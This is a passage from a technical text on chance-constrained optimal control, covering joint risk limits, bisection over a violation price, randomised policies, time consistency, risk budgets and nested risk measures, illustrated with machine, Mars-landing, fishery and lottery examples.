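After a regulator or designer chooses a tolerance and a horizon, the next step is to find the policy that earns the most reward within them. A computer can compare all 59,049 schedules for the three-speed machine, but most real problems have too many policies for that. Dynamic programming, the standard shortcut, does not work directly with a joint chance constraint.

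Dynamic programming works backwards from the end of the horizon. It finds the best last action in each state, uses the results to find the best action one step earlier, and continues back to the start. For the machine without a safety requirement, this takes only 30 evaluations, one for each speed in each of the ten shifts.

The shortcut works only if the current state contains everything that matters for the best continuation, and under a joint limit it may not. Suppose the cart from the earlier example can leave its safe positions, 1 to 9, and come back, and that it is now at 8. If it has never left, the run is safe so far, and the operator's pushes can affect whether it stays safe. If it was at 10 a moment ago, the run already counts as a violation, whatever she does next. The best push may differ between the two cases even though the position is the same.

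The acceptable risk at position 8 also depends on the risks the policy takes elsewhere, which a backward calculation has not yet determined.

### Charging for every unsafe step

Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014), in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, avoided both difficulties by limiting the expected number of unsafe steps instead. By Boole's inequality, this also keeps the violation probability within the tolerance. The expected number is a sum over steps, so dynamic programming can add a penalty λ for each unsafe step without tracking the history. Their algorithm solves the problem for one value of λ, computes the expected number of unsafe steps, and adjusts λ until that number is within the tolerance.

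The method was developed for spacecraft, which sometimes have to manage risk without help from the ground. When the Curiosity rover landed on Mars in 2012, the signal delay between Mars and Earth was 14 minutes, while the landing took 7. Mission operators were already using probability limits. Before landing the earlier rovers Spirit and Opportunity, they decided whether to correct the course by checking whether the probability of a safe landing was above 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity.

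The main test simulated a landing on real Martian terrain, a 2 km by 2 km square divided into four million cells. The lander could correct its course in three stages, by up to 3,000, 20 and 6 metres, and each stage added a random error. Landing on a steep slope or a rock counted as a failure. The objective was to shorten the rover's later drive to several scientific targets.

| Risk limit | Chosen landing area | Risk of the computed policy | Expected drive |
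|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | near target D | 0.990% | 637.81 m |
| 0.1% | near target E | 0.016% | 644.82 m |
| 0.01% | near target E | 0.0094% | 645.54 m |

Reducing the risk by a factor of about 100 added less than 8 metres to the expected driving distance. In 40 further runs with randomly placed targets, the algorithm tried 16 values of λ on average and took about three minutes.

In a simulated Moon landing with a 10% risk limit, the planner also chose the flight path from Earth. Raising the limit on flight time from 10 to 100 days allowed a steeper arrival. This shrank the area where the lander might come down and shortened the expected drive from 676.5 to 648.5 metres.

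### Adding one bit to the state

A penalty for every unsafe step can favour the more dangerous of two policies. Schmid and colleagues give an example with three steps and equal costs. One policy becomes unsafe at the first step with probability 0.1 and then stays unsafe. The other becomes unsafe at the last step with probability 0.2. The expected numbers of unsafe steps are 0.3 and 0.2, so the penalty favours the second policy however large λ is, even though that policy is twice as likely to violate the constraint.

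Their own method, published in 2023, counts each unsafe run once:

1. Add a bit b to the state. It starts at 1 and changes permanently to 0 when the system leaves the safe set.
2. Choose a value λ and add it to the total reward if b is still 1 at the end. (Schmid and colleagues minimise a cost, so they subtract λ.)
3. Solve the enlarged problem backwards.
4. Calculate the violation probability of the resulting policy. Raise λ if it is above the tolerance and lower λ if it is not, halving the range of possible values each time. This search is called bisection.
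5. Choose at random between the best policies for the two ends of the remaining range, with probabilities that make the overall violation probability equal to the tolerance.

The backward calculation in step 3 is

J_N(s, b) = λb

J_t(s, b) = max over actions a of { r(s, a) + E[J_{t+1}(s′, b′)] }

where s′ and b′ are the next state and the next value of the bit. The expected value of b at the end is the probability of a safe run, so the calculation maximises expected reward plus λ times that probability. A reward of λ for ending safe has the same effect as a penalty of λ for a violation, so λ is the implied price of violation.

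The bit at most doubles the number of states. Once b is 0, the agent can no longer earn the reward λ, so the best continuation is the same for every λ and needs to be computed only once.

Before searching for λ, the designer checks two special cases. If the policy with the highest reward already meets the limit, no search is needed. If even the safest policy breaks the limit, the problem has no solution. Otherwise, the search works because raising λ never makes the policy less safe.

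Suppose the operator of the original machine tolerates a failure probability of at most 0.05 over ten shifts. The bit is unnecessary here, because a machine that is still running cannot have failed. Running at Fast throughout yields 47.81 units but exceeds the tolerance, while Slow yields 10 units and carries no risk. Schmid and colleagues set the upper end of the range by dividing the difference in reward by the safest policy's margin below the tolerance, which here gives (47.81 − 10)/0.05, or about 756. The lower end is 0, so the first value to try is the midpoint, 378.

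| λ | Best schedule | Violation probability | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 378 | Medium in all ten shifts | 0.0100 | lower λ |
| 189 | Fast in all ten shifts | 0.0956 | raise λ |
| 284 | Medium in all ten shifts | 0.0100 | lower λ |
| 236 | Medium in all ten shifts | 0.0100 | lower λ |
| 213 | Medium in six, then Fast in four | 0.0452 | lower λ |
| 201 | Medium in two, then Fast in eight | 0.0791 | raise λ |
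| 207 | Medium in four, then Fast in six | 0.0623 | raise λ |
| 210 | Medium in five, then Fast in five | 0.0538 | stop and mix |

The operator now chooses at random between the schedules for 213 and 210. She picks the safer one with probability (0.0538 − 0.05)/(0.0538 − 0.0452), or about 0.44. This makes the overall violation probability 0.05 and the expected output 38.56 units.

Schmid and colleagues also bound how far such a mixture can fall short of the best possible policy. The shortfall is at most a quarter of the remaining range of λ, and usually much less. In this example, their more precise formula gives a bound of 0.006 units.

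### Why the best policy may need a random choice

No value of λ gives a schedule with a violation probability of exactly 0.05. As λ falls past about 210.8, the best schedule changes from four Fast shifts to five, and the violation probability jumps from 0.0452 to 0.0538. The best single schedule within the tolerance yields 37.54 units, about one unit less than randomising does.

Two policies are always enough for the mixture. Each policy corresponds to a point in a plane, with violation probability on one axis and expected reward on the other. Random choices between policies fill in the straight lines between their points. Any point on the upper edge of the resulting shape either corresponds to a single policy or lies on a line between the points of two policies. If the edge has no straight stretches, a single policy without randomisation is optimal for every tolerance.

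*Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2024) replaces the search with two linear programs, which are optimisation problems with a linear objective and linear constraints. The first finds the right λ, and the second finds all the policies that are optimal for it. This gives the exact answer for models with finitely many states and actions, whereas bisection may only approach it.

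In one experiment, a robot had to reach a target with probability 0.6. One policy succeeded 64.04% of the time at an average cost of 13.57, and another succeeded 51.72% of the time at a cost of 10.45. Choosing the first policy with probability 0.67 and the second otherwise gave a success rate of exactly 60% at a cost of 12.55. That rate holds for a model with only 121 positions. When the robot could be anywhere in the area, the same mixture succeeded 55.81% of the time.

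The Mars simulation shows how little randomizing between policies may gain. With a limit of 0.1%, no value of λ gave a risk close to the limit, because the best landing area jumped from D to E. The computed policy therefore had a risk of only 0.016%. If the planner chose the first policy in the table with probability 0.086 and the second otherwise, the risk would be 0.1% and the expected drive would be about 0.6 metres shorter. Few mission managers would want to defend a random choice after a crash near D when the expected saving was so small.

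The machine's operator would face a similar question. She makes the random choice once, before the first shift, and keeps the result. In 56% of jobs, she follows a schedule with a violation probability of 0.0538, which would break the limit if anyone assessed compliance after the draw.

### Violating the constraint on purpose

Schmid and colleagues warn that optimal policies under a joint chance constraint can be "controversial". After a violation, the bit is 0 and the policy pursues reward alone. Before any violation, the policy may deliberately leave the safe set if staying inside would sacrifice much reward and the constraint still allows some probability of violation. In their 2024 paper, they call this behaviour "hedonistic".

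In one simulation, a robot drove towards a point for 20 steps and had to avoid a restricted area with probability 0.9. Its cost at each step was its squared distance from the point. With the earlier method, which penalised every unsafe step, a robot that entered the area tended to leave it as quickly as possible. With the new method, it kept driving through, because the run had already failed. Both policies were safe in 90% of runs, but the average cost was 7,260 for the new method and 7,580 for the earlier one. The new method's behaviour would be unacceptable if the restricted area were a playground, because the robot should then leave quickly even after it has entered.

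In their fisheries example, breaking the constraint has more serious consequences. A manager wants to catch as many fish as possible in 100 time steps while ensuring a probability of at least 0.75 that the stock never falls below 13 units. Below that level, the simulated stock almost never recovers, even if all fishing stops. Growth, natural deaths and the catch all vary at random.

The new method yields an average catch of 130.13 units, compared with 121.69 when the same algorithm charges a penalty for every unsafe step. (The original version of the earlier method would find no solution here, because Boole's inequality overstates the risk too much.) Both policies are safe with probability 0.75, but they deplete the stock in different ways:

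- With a single penalty, the policy fishes more heavily early on. If the stock gets into serious danger, the policy tries to catch whatever is left, since a collapse costs the same whenever it happens.
- With a penalty for every unsafe step, an early collapse is very expensive. The policy therefore protects the stock for most of the period and deliberately crashes it near the end, when few penalties remain.

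A fishing community would be unlikely to accept either policy. The algorithm correctly solves the problem it is given, but the formulation allows the stock to collapse in a quarter of cases and gives no value to fish that remain after step 100. A policy can therefore score higher by risking collapse up to that limit and leaving fewer fish at the end.

Schmid and colleagues conclude that the standard problem suits tasks that start afresh after each run, repeat many times, and have constraints that no longer matter after a violation. A fishery does not start afresh after each run. A designer could discourage a final crash by giving the stock that remains at the end a value, but she would have to choose that value.

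### Counting only the cost of safe runs

In June 2026, Schmid and colleagues proposed minimising the cost of safe runs only in tasks where a violation is an irreversible failure. The standard problem averages the cost over all runs, so a failed run with a low cost improves the average. They argue that a drone's battery use is irrelevant if the drone crashes.

Their one-step example has two actions. One costs nothing and always fails, while the other costs 1 and succeeds half the time. The required probability of success is 0.25. In the standard problem, the best policy takes the costly action only half the time, which gives a success probability of 0.25 and an average cost of 0.5. Always taking the costly action would double both. Under the remedy, failing deliberately has no advantage, because every successful run costs 1 under either policy.

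The method gives each run a weight between 0 and 1, with failed runs getting 0, and chooses the weights together with the policy. It minimises the expected weighted cost while requiring the weighted probability of a safe run to reach the required level.

Safe runs whose cost exceeds a threshold also get a weight of 0. If these runs counted, the policy could improve its score by making a high-cost safe run fail. The method tracks each run's accumulated cost by adding it to the state.

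The main experiments used a simulated robot that had 15 steps to reach a target without touching an obstacle. A run that ended short of the target also counted as unsafe. The cost was the sum of the robot's speeds over the run, and the required probability of a safe run was 0.6. The table shows average costs over 1,000 simulated runs of each policy.

| Environment | Safe runs: standard | Safe runs: remedy | Unsafe runs: standard | Unsafe runs: remedy | All runs: standard | All runs: remedy |
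|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple obstacle | 16.38 | 16.23 | 0.96 | 6.85 | 9.84 | 12.53 |
| Obstacle with a slit | 16.23 | 14.31 | 0.68 | 6.75 | 9.46 | 11.39 |
| Zigzag | 13.30 | 12.63 | 0.72 | 6.83 | 8.47 | 10.16 |
| Round obstacles | 9.21 | 7.04 | 0.73 | 4.10 | 5.85 | 5.93 |

The standard policy's unsafe runs had almost no cost because the robot barely moved. Staying near the start is the lowest-cost way to fail, so the policy used the allowed violation probability on such runs and took a cautious route in the others. Accepting a lower level of safety therefore did not reduce the cost of the successful runs. In the slit environment, it only increased the number of runs in which the robot stayed near the start.

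Under the remedy, the robot fails because it takes risks on the way to the target. In the environment with the slit, it can use the slit as a shortcut, and its safe runs cost 12% less than under the standard policy. In an experiment that varied λ, the robot switched from the slit to the longer route when λ rose from 16 to 20. The share of safe runs rose from 0.47 to 0.96, and their average cost rose from 12.63 to 16.99. Most people would expect a tolerance to provide this trade of risk for performance.

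The main disadvantage is a higher average cost over all runs, which rises by 20% with the slit, from 9.46 to 11.39. The trade-off varies considerably between obstacles. Among the round obstacles, the cost of safe runs falls by 24% and the overall average rises by only 1%. With the simple obstacle, the cost of safe runs falls by just 1%, while the overall average rises by 27%. The comparison is slightly uneven because the search for λ was approximate. The averages imply that with the slit, about 56% of the standard policy's runs were safe, compared with 61% under the remedy.

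A designer who pays for every run may reasonably prefer the standard problem. If a delivery company can cancel an order cheaply, giving up early may be better than losing a robot halfway. The remedy also ignores how much a run costs once it has failed or passed the cost threshold, which could matter if failed runs use scarce fuel.

Policies with different levels of safety can score equally well under the remedy. In the one-step example, always taking the costly action and giving successes half weight scores the same as taking it half the time and giving them full weight. Schmid and colleagues therefore describe a second calculation that selects the safest of the optimal policies. They found no measurable ambiguity of this kind in the robot experiments.

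The extra state also makes the calculation larger. Tracking 225 levels of accumulated cost increased the number of states from 2,500 to 562,500, and the calculation took 80 to 110 seconds for each value of λ. Reinforcement learning took longer and gave worse results in three of the four environments.

### Joint limits without an end date

All these methods start the calculation at the last step. Cordiano and colleagues extended the approach to infinite horizons in August 2026. They use both the bit that records whether the run has been safe so far and the marker, described earlier, for the first unsafe step.

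They also add the current discount factor γᵗ to the state. Their problem discounts the running cost but not the violation probability, so a violation counts for more relative to the cost of the current step as time passes. The best action in the same physical state can therefore change over time.

For the original machine, suppose the operator discounts output by a factor of 0.9 per shift and tolerates a violation probability of at most 0.01 over an unlimited horizon. With λ = 750, a violation in the first shift counts as much as losing 750 units of that shift's output, and one in the eleventh counts as much as losing 750/0.9¹⁰, or about 2,150 units. The best policy runs the machine at Medium for ten shifts and then at Slow forever. Its violation probability is 0.00996, and its discounted output is about 22.9 units, compared with 10 for Slow throughout.

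The operator takes her risks first, while output still carries a high weight. This is the reverse of the ten-shift job, where the best schedules used Fast at the end because an early failure would have meant losing later production.

The method assumes that the dynamics and the cost are continuous, that the cost of each step is bounded, and that the safe set and the set of possible actions are closed and bounded. At least one policy must keep the violation probability strictly below the limit. The system must also have probability zero of landing exactly on the boundary of the safe set, because a tiny change in position there would change the bit.

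Cordiano and colleagues use neural networks to approximate the value of each state in advance, so the controller only has to look one step ahead during operation. The disturbances to their test robot never exceed 0.3 in either direction, so the experiment does not test the unbounded noise that their theory allows. After the first violation, their policy minimises cost without regard to safety.

Their most surprising claim is that the search for λ leads to a single policy, without randomisation, that meets the limit and is optimal. The proof seems to need an extra condition, because it assumes that the violation probabilities of successive policies converge when λ does. In the ten-shift example with a tolerance of 0.05, the search can keep switching between schedules with violation probabilities of 0.0452 and 0.0538 as λ approaches 210.8. The claim is more plausible for systems in which a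 small change in λ always leads to a small change in risk. The Mars simulation, where a small change in λ moved the landing area from D to E, suggests that designers should check whether their system meets this condition before they rely on the claim.

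## Keeping the requirement consistent as information arrives

The methods in the previous section compute a policy once, before the first step. The decision maker may later receive an inspection report or a forecast, or see which state the system has reached. As with the coin toss described earlier, a plan that met her tolerance at the start can fail when she checks the remaining steps against that same tolerance, and free information can then leave her worse off.

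Suppose an operator can perform an act that yields 10 units but causes a violation if a hazard is present. The hazard has probability 0.05, the tolerance is also 0.05, and declining the act yields nothing. Without further information, the risk is exactly at the tolerance, so the act is permitted and she earns 10 units.

A free inspection now tells her for certain whether the hazard is present. If she applies the limit again after reading the report, she takes the act in 95% of cases and expects 9.5 units. A weaker inspection reveals the hazard with probability 0.02 and otherwise leaves its probability at 0.03/0.98, or about 0.031. The act then meets the limit in 98% of cases, and she expects 9.8 units. The value of information is the resulting change in expected yield, so the perfect inspection is worth −0.5 units and the weaker one −0.2. An operator who cares only about yield within the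 limit would give up as much as half a unit to avoid reading the perfect inspection's report.

| | No inspection | Weaker inspection | Perfect inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected yield, limit applied again after the report | 10 | 9.8 | 9.5 |
| Violation probability, limit applied again | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Expected yield, limit applied once to the whole plan | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Yield minus a penalty of 100 units per violation | 5 | 6.8 | 9.5 |

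The second row shows that each inspection prevents violations. The operator loses 10 units of yield for each violation prevented, and an objective that counts only yield leaves out the benefit of preventing it. The last row includes that benefit through a penalty of 100 units for violations. With this penalty, the operator makes exactly the same choices as under the re-applied limit, but both inspections now have a positive value.

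A vague signal can do more harm than a perfect one. If a forecast moves the hazard to 0.06 half the time and to 0.04 the other half, the operator must decline the act half the time and expects to earn only 5 units. Information can also help under the re-applied limit if the act is initially forbidden. With a prior hazard of 0.08, the operator earns nothing without an inspection and expects 9.2 units with a perfect one.

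### Blau's dilemma

Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, published an example with the same order of values from chance-constrained programming, the branch of optimisation that limits the probability of breaking a constraint. The expected value of perfect information was lower than that of sample information, and both were negative. Neither should happen to someone who maximises expected utility, because she can do anything with perfect information that she could do with sample information, and she can ignore either if it is free.

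Abraham Charnes and William Cooper, two of the founders of chance-constrained programming, were not persuaded. In *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975), they separated the two parts of the dilemma and referred to results that Blau "believes" lead to a dilemma. They also complained that he had only sketched the connection he saw with the dispute between Bayesian and classical statistics.

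One possible answer to Blau comes from *Some Special P-Models in Chance-Constrained Programming* (1967), which treated problems with total and conditional probability constraints as separate models. A total constraint limits the probability of violation as assessed at the start, while a conditional one limits it given what the decision maker has observed. On this view, the operator who re-applies her limit changes models between the first column of the table and the other two, and the difference in yield is what she loses by using the stricter model. This distinction explains the gap but does not settle which model she should use.

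A decade later, in *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models*, Jagannathan (1985) tried to value sample information in the ordinary Bayesian way. He assumed that the decision maker knows the form of a probability distribution but not its parameters, and can observe a random sample before deciding. He derived the expected value of that sample, first for models in which a later decision can correct a shortfall and then for chance-constrained ones.

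LaValle (1987), in *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”*, objected that Jagannathan had solved a different problem by introducing a utility function, so the good behaviour of information in that problem did not refute Blau. According to Jagannathan's reply, *Response* (1987), LaValle claimed that the utility function had to be linear in one of its arguments, F₁. Jagannathan gave a counterexample and traced the claim to a result that LaValle had misstated.

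If F₁ is the probability of meeting a constraint, a utility that is linear in F₁ amounts to a fixed penalty per violation. The value of any plan is then an average over the possible signals. Choosing the best act after each signal therefore does at least as well as choosing one act for all of them, so information can't have a negative value. This averaging argument fails if the utility isn't linear in F₁.

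In *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, Nau (1987) then used Jagannathan's own numerical example to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

LaValle seems to be right about what a utility function can prove here. In the table, the penalty of 100 leads to the same acts as the re-applied limit in all three columns, but the two approaches give different answers about whether the operator should want the inspection. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* builds on Garstka's related distinction between mathematical and economic equivalence. It argues that moving from models that penalize a shortfall to chance-constrained ones sacrifices much of their practical usefulness. That dispute did not end in agreement either. In *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response*, Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1984)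 answered that Charnes and Cooper had attacked a side issue and left the earlier paper's conclusions untouched.

### Paying for ignorance or violating knowingly

The operator could instead apply the limit once, to the whole plan. She then acts whatever the inspection reveals, earns 10 units and causes a violation with probability 0.05, exactly the tolerance. The inspection neither helps nor harms her. The drawback is that in 5% of cases she learns that the hazard is present and goes ahead anyway, as in the computed policies that included planned exits from the safe set.

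Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, retell an example by Haviv that shows this conflict more sharply. A person has a 10% chance of winning a lottery. Whether she wins or loses, she then chooses whether to squander or save her money, and she wants to keep the probability of bankruptcy at or below 0.3.

| Outcome and choice | Satisfaction | Probability of bankruptcy |
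|---|---|---|
| Win and squander | 50 | 1 |
| Win and save | 30 | 0.05 |
| Lose and squander | 20 | 0.4 |
| Lose and save | 10 | 0.2 |

Before the draw, the best fixed plan is to squander after a win and save after a loss. Its probability of bankruptcy is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, and its expected satisfaction is 14. If she wins and applies the limit of 0.3 again, squandering is forbidden because it would certainly bankrupt her. She saves instead, and the expected satisfaction of what she actually does is 12. This is a failure of time consistency, the property that a plan judged best at the start is still allowed and best when the decision maker reviews it later.

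The better interpretation of the limit depends partly on who has to justify the decision. A plant manager who goes ahead after a report of a hazard can hardly defend himself by pointing to days when the report was clean, so for him the limit has to hold given what he knows. A mission planner who judges a spacecraft design over all the conditions it might meet has a better case for a single limit on the whole plan, at least if the people at risk accepted that plan in advance.

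However, re-applying the limit after every report gives an operator an incentive to skip inspections, because skipping them can raise her yield. A regulator who wants the limit to hold after every report should also make the inspections compulsory.

### Why zero tolerance avoids the conflict

Neither problem arises under an almost-sure guarantee. For any fixed plan, the violation probability before a signal is the average of the probabilities after it:

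P(violation) = Σᵢ P(signal i) × P(violation | signal i)

No term in this sum is negative, so if the left side is zero, the violation probability after every signal that can occur must be zero. A plan that met the limit at the start therefore still meets it after every signal, and applying the limit once has the same effect as reapplying it after each signal. The decision maker can always keep to the original plan, so information cannot reduce her expected reward.

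Information can still increase what the operator earns. With a tolerance of zero in the first example, she has to decline the act without an inspection, and earns nothing. The perfect inspection lets her take the act whenever the hazard is absent, which is worth 9.5 units. The weaker inspection is worth nothing because it never rules the hazard out.

No tolerance δ strictly between zero and one has this property. For any such δ, the conflict reappears when a hazard has probability δ and a perfect inspection is available. Zero tolerance therefore has an advantage that does not depend on how bad a violation is, although the designer still has to give up any reward that is incompatible with the guarantee.

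Chow and Pavone report similar arguments by Haviv and by Ross and Varadarajan that a constrained problem is time consistent if its constraints hold along every possible history. Chow and Pavone object that such conditions either cover only a small class of problems or take exponential time to check. This objection is weaker when the model is finite and the decision maker sees the state, because the safe-kernel algorithm then checks the condition quickly.

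The proof also assumes that the signal is possible under the model. If the cart's operator sees a disturbance that her model rules out, the equation does not apply, and she has to revise the model and recompute the kernel.

### What happens when the tolerance is renewed

With a positive tolerance, repeated reviews can also make a plan more dangerous. Suppose the machine's operator can set the failure risk of each shift to any value. Before every shift, she allows herself a failure probability of 0.01 over the shifts that remain and spreads it evenly. The first shift gets a risk of 0.01/10, the second 0.01/9, and so on, until the last gets the full 0.01. The probability of a failure over the whole job is then about 0.029, nearly three times the tolerance. Over 1,000 shifts, the same method gives a failure probability of about 0.072.

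Spreading the risk evenly is a fairly mild case. An operator who prefers to take her risks early can plan to run at Fast today and at Slow for the rest of the job. This plan has a failure probability of exactly 0.01. If she makes the same plan every day, she runs at Fast throughout, and the failure probability over the whole job rises to 0.0956. Each plan respects her joint limit, but replanning daily turns it into a stage-wise limit.

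The damage is greater when the job has no end date. In the previous section's discounted example, the best policy under a tolerance of 0.01 used Medium for ten shifts and Slow forever after. An operator who solves that problem again before each shift, with a fresh tolerance, always starts the ten Medium shifts over. She never switches to Slow, and the machine eventually breaks with probability one.

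A limit that starts afresh in every state can even leave no stable policy. *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2021) shows this with an agent that moves between two positions. Failure lies to the left of the first position, and the goal lies to the right of the second. In the first position, the agent chooses a direction and moves that way with probability p, and otherwise moves the opposite way. In the second, it has no choice, and it reaches the goal with probability 1 − p and otherwise returns to the first position. Every move has a penalty of 1, so the agent prefers short runs, even those that end in failure.

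With p = 0.9, the failure probabilities from the first position are:

| Choice in the first position | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Right on every visit | 0.526 |
| Left now, right on any later visit | 0.947 |
| Left on every visit | 0.989 |

Suppose the limit is 0.95. If the agent expects to go right on later visits, going left now is allowed and quicker. But Lee and colleagues want a deterministic policy that depends only on the position, so going left now means going left on every visit, which breaks the limit. The agent then has to switch to right, which makes left look acceptable again, so a learning algorithm that follows this reasoning switches back and forth forever.

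The same thing happens at lower risk limits, which are more realistic safety standards than 0.95. If reaching the left end caused damage only once in a hundred times, a limit of 0.0095 would have the same effect. Lee and colleagues propose an algorithm with recursive constraints that prevents the switching, and an approximate version that needs less computation and errs on the side of safety.

### Carrying a risk budget

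The operator can avoid renewing her tolerance by tracking how much of it remains at each time and state. This remainder, called the risk budget, starts at δ, never falls below zero, and is set to 1 once a violation has happened. At each step, she chooses an action and assigns a budget to every possible next state so that the average of these budgets does not exceed the current budget.

This rule is enough to enforce the joint limit. Since the average budget never rises, it is at most δ at the end of the horizon. Every run with a violation ends with a budget of 1, and no run ends with less than 0, so the average is at least the violation probability. That probability is therefore at most δ, however often the decision maker replans, as long as each new plan starts from the remaining budget.

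If the machine's operator has a budget b and runs a shift with failure risk p, the largest budget she can carry forward after a successful shift is (b − p)/(1 − p). Starting from 0.01, one shift at Medium leaves her with 0.00901, and nine leave her with 0.00105, which is enough for a last shift at Medium but not at Fast. With a renewed tolerance of 0.01, she could have run that last shift at Fast.

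Chow and Pavone's *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints* (2015) turns this kind of bookkeeping into dynamic programming. The state consists of the physical state x and a remaining threshold r, and the equation is

V(x, r) = minimum over the action u and the next thresholds r′ of { c(x, u) + E[V(x′, r′(x′))] }

subject to d(x, u) + ρ(r′(x′)) ≤ r. Here c is the running cost, d is the safety cost of the step and ρ is a risk measure applied to the next thresholds. If ρ is the expectation and d charges 1 for a violation when it happens, this gives the risk-budget rule, except that the method books the violation as a cost instead of as a budget of 1.

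The calculation is harder than ordinary dynamic programming because r can take any value in an interval and the decision maker must choose one threshold for each possible next state. The method never assigns a state a threshold below the lowest one that any policy can meet from that state.

Suppose a ship may leave harbour only if its probability of sinking is at most 0.05. A storm comes with probability 0.2, in which case every course carries a 0.1 risk of sinking, and there is no risk otherwise. The overall risk of the voyage is 0.02, which is within the limit. But if the captain applies the limit again during the storm, no course meets it, including the one back to harbour.

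There are several ways to deal with this:

- Eisner, Kaplan and Soden, as *A Note on the E-Model of Chance-Constrained Programming with Random b-Vector* recounts, proposed an approach that allows only decisions from which a feasible decision remains at every later stage. If the limit of 0.05 applies afresh in the storm, the ship has to stay in harbour. They called this approach "safety-first", but it differs from the rule of minimising the violation probability discussed earlier.
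- Lee and colleagues would let the agent choose the least unsafe action when no action meets the limit.
- With a risk budget, the captain assigns 0.1 to the storm and 0 to calm weather. The average is 0.02, so she may sail, and the plan still passes if the storm arrives.

The budget makes the plan consistent, but it does not prevent the operator from knowingly violating the requirement. In the inspection example, she can assign a budget of 1 to the report that the hazard is present and 0 to the report that it is absent. The average, weighted by the probability of each report, is 0.05, and she takes the act in both cases. If she assigns 0.05 to both reports, she is re-applying the limit after each report. The two readings of the tolerance are therefore different ways of dividing the same budget.

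The lottery shows the same thing. Chow and Pavone apply their method to it and report that the best consistent plan is to save in both cases, with a satisfaction of 12. But their constraint also allows a threshold of 1 after a win and 0.2 after a loss, because the average is 0.28. The person can then squander after a win, which raises the satisfaction to 14. The method therefore makes the original plan consistent by setting a threshold in advance that permits the bankruptcy.

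A designer who finds this unacceptable can cap the budget that any single state may receive. A cap of 0.3 would stop the lottery winner from squandering, and a cap of 0.5 would stop the operator from acting on a report that the hazard is present. Information can then have a negative value again, because a signal can push an act over the cap. The designer has to decide which fault matters more, but she can write that decision into the specification.

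### Risk measures that stay consistent

The conflict so far comes from a threshold that stays fixed while probabilities change. A risk measure can also be inconsistent by itself. *A Framework for Time-Consistent, Risk-Averse Model Predictive Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) gives an example in which a quantity moves up or down twice, and a loss of 100 occurs if it moves once in each direction. The probability of an upward move is either 0.4 or 0.6, and a cautious evaluator uses whichever value gives the larger expected loss.

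After the first move, the loss occurs if the second move goes the other way, which has a probability of up to 0.6. The evaluator therefore rates the risk at 60, whatever the first move was. Before the first move, the probability of one move in each direction is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 under both values, so she rates the risk at 48. She therefore prefers the gamble to a certain loss of 50 before the first move, but is sure to prefer the certain loss after it.

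Limits on variance can produce even stranger behaviour. In another of Chow and Pavone's examples, the first stage costs 0 or 10 with equal probability and the second stage costs 10, so the total is 10 or 20 and its variance is 25. If the limit is below 25, the decision maker has to choose a policy that spends 20 in the second stage whenever the first was free. The total is then always 20 and the variance is zero, but she spends 10 more than necessary whenever the first stage is free.

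A time-consistent risk measure rules out the reversal in the first example. If two plans have the same costs up to some later time, and one is no riskier than the other from then on in every situation that can arise, it must be no riskier today either. Designers can build such a measure by nesting, which means applying a one-step measure to the last step, then applying it to the result one step earlier, and continuing back to the start:

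risk = Z₀ + ρ₀(Z₁ + ρ₁(Z₂ + … + ρ_{N−1}(Z_N)…))

Z_t is the cost at time t, and ρ_t is the one-step-ahead measure applied at time t. In the example, the evaluator applies her measure to the two later ratings of 60 and gets 60 today. Chow and Pavone cite a theorem by Ruszczyński that every time-consistent measure has this nested form under weak assumptions.

Nesting does not change the expectation, since an average of averages is the overall average, and it does not change the worst case either. Chow and Pavone cite Shapiro for the result that these are the only two time-consistent measures among coherent risk measures applied directly to the total cost. Coherent measures satisfy four conditions, one of which is that doubling every loss doubles the risk. Exponential risk is also time consistent, but it is not coherent because it fails the doubling condition.

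A constraint can be time-inconsistent even when it uses a time-consistent risk measure. The violation probability is time-consistent because it is the expectation of a yes-or-no loss, yet a fixed limit on it caused every conflict in the inspection example. Besides choosing a time-consistent measure, the designer has to let the threshold change with the state, as the risk budget does.

### The risk attitude that nesting brings in

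Suppose the designer measures each shift of the machine by CVaR over the worst 5% of cases. Let v be the nested risk of the shifts after the present one. At Medium, the present shift leads to a failure, counted as 1, with probability 0.001, and otherwise to v. The worst 5% of cases consist of the 0.1% with a failure and another 4.9% without one, so the nested risk including the present shift is

(0.001 × 1 + 0.049 × v) / 0.05 = 0.02 + 0.98v

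Ten rounds of this calculation, starting from v = 0 after the last shift, give 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 0.183. This is the failure probability of a machine whose risk in every shift is 0.02 instead of 0.001, so the designer has in effect multiplied the risk of each shift by 20.

The factor of 20 can be interpreted as an allowance for error in the probability model. A coherent risk measure equals the largest expected loss over some set of probability models. For CVaR over the worst 5%, the set contains every model that makes no outcome more than 20 times as likely as the original model does. Nesting takes the worst of these models separately at each step. A designer who uses nesting plans as if her estimate of every shift's risk could be too low by a factor of 20. That may be reasonable if nobody has tested the machine, but it is hard to defend if the risk estimate comes from millions of recorded shifts.

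Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian (2012) argue in *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* that nesting a risk measure does not necessarily give a higher figure than applying it once to the total, although managers they spoke to expected nested measures to be "overly conservative" because caution compounds over time. For Medium, the nested CVaR is 0.183, slightly less than the 0.199 from a single CVaR over all ten shifts. The two figures compare very differently in other cases.

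| Case | Failure probability | Single CVaR, worst 5% | Nested CVaR, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium for ten shifts | 0.00996 | 0.199 | 0.183 |
| Risk of 0.05 in one shift | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| Risk of 0.005 in each of ten shifts | 0.0489 | 0.978 | 0.651 |
| Risk of 0.0025 in one shift, without warning | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Warning with probability 0.05, then failure with probability 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 1 |

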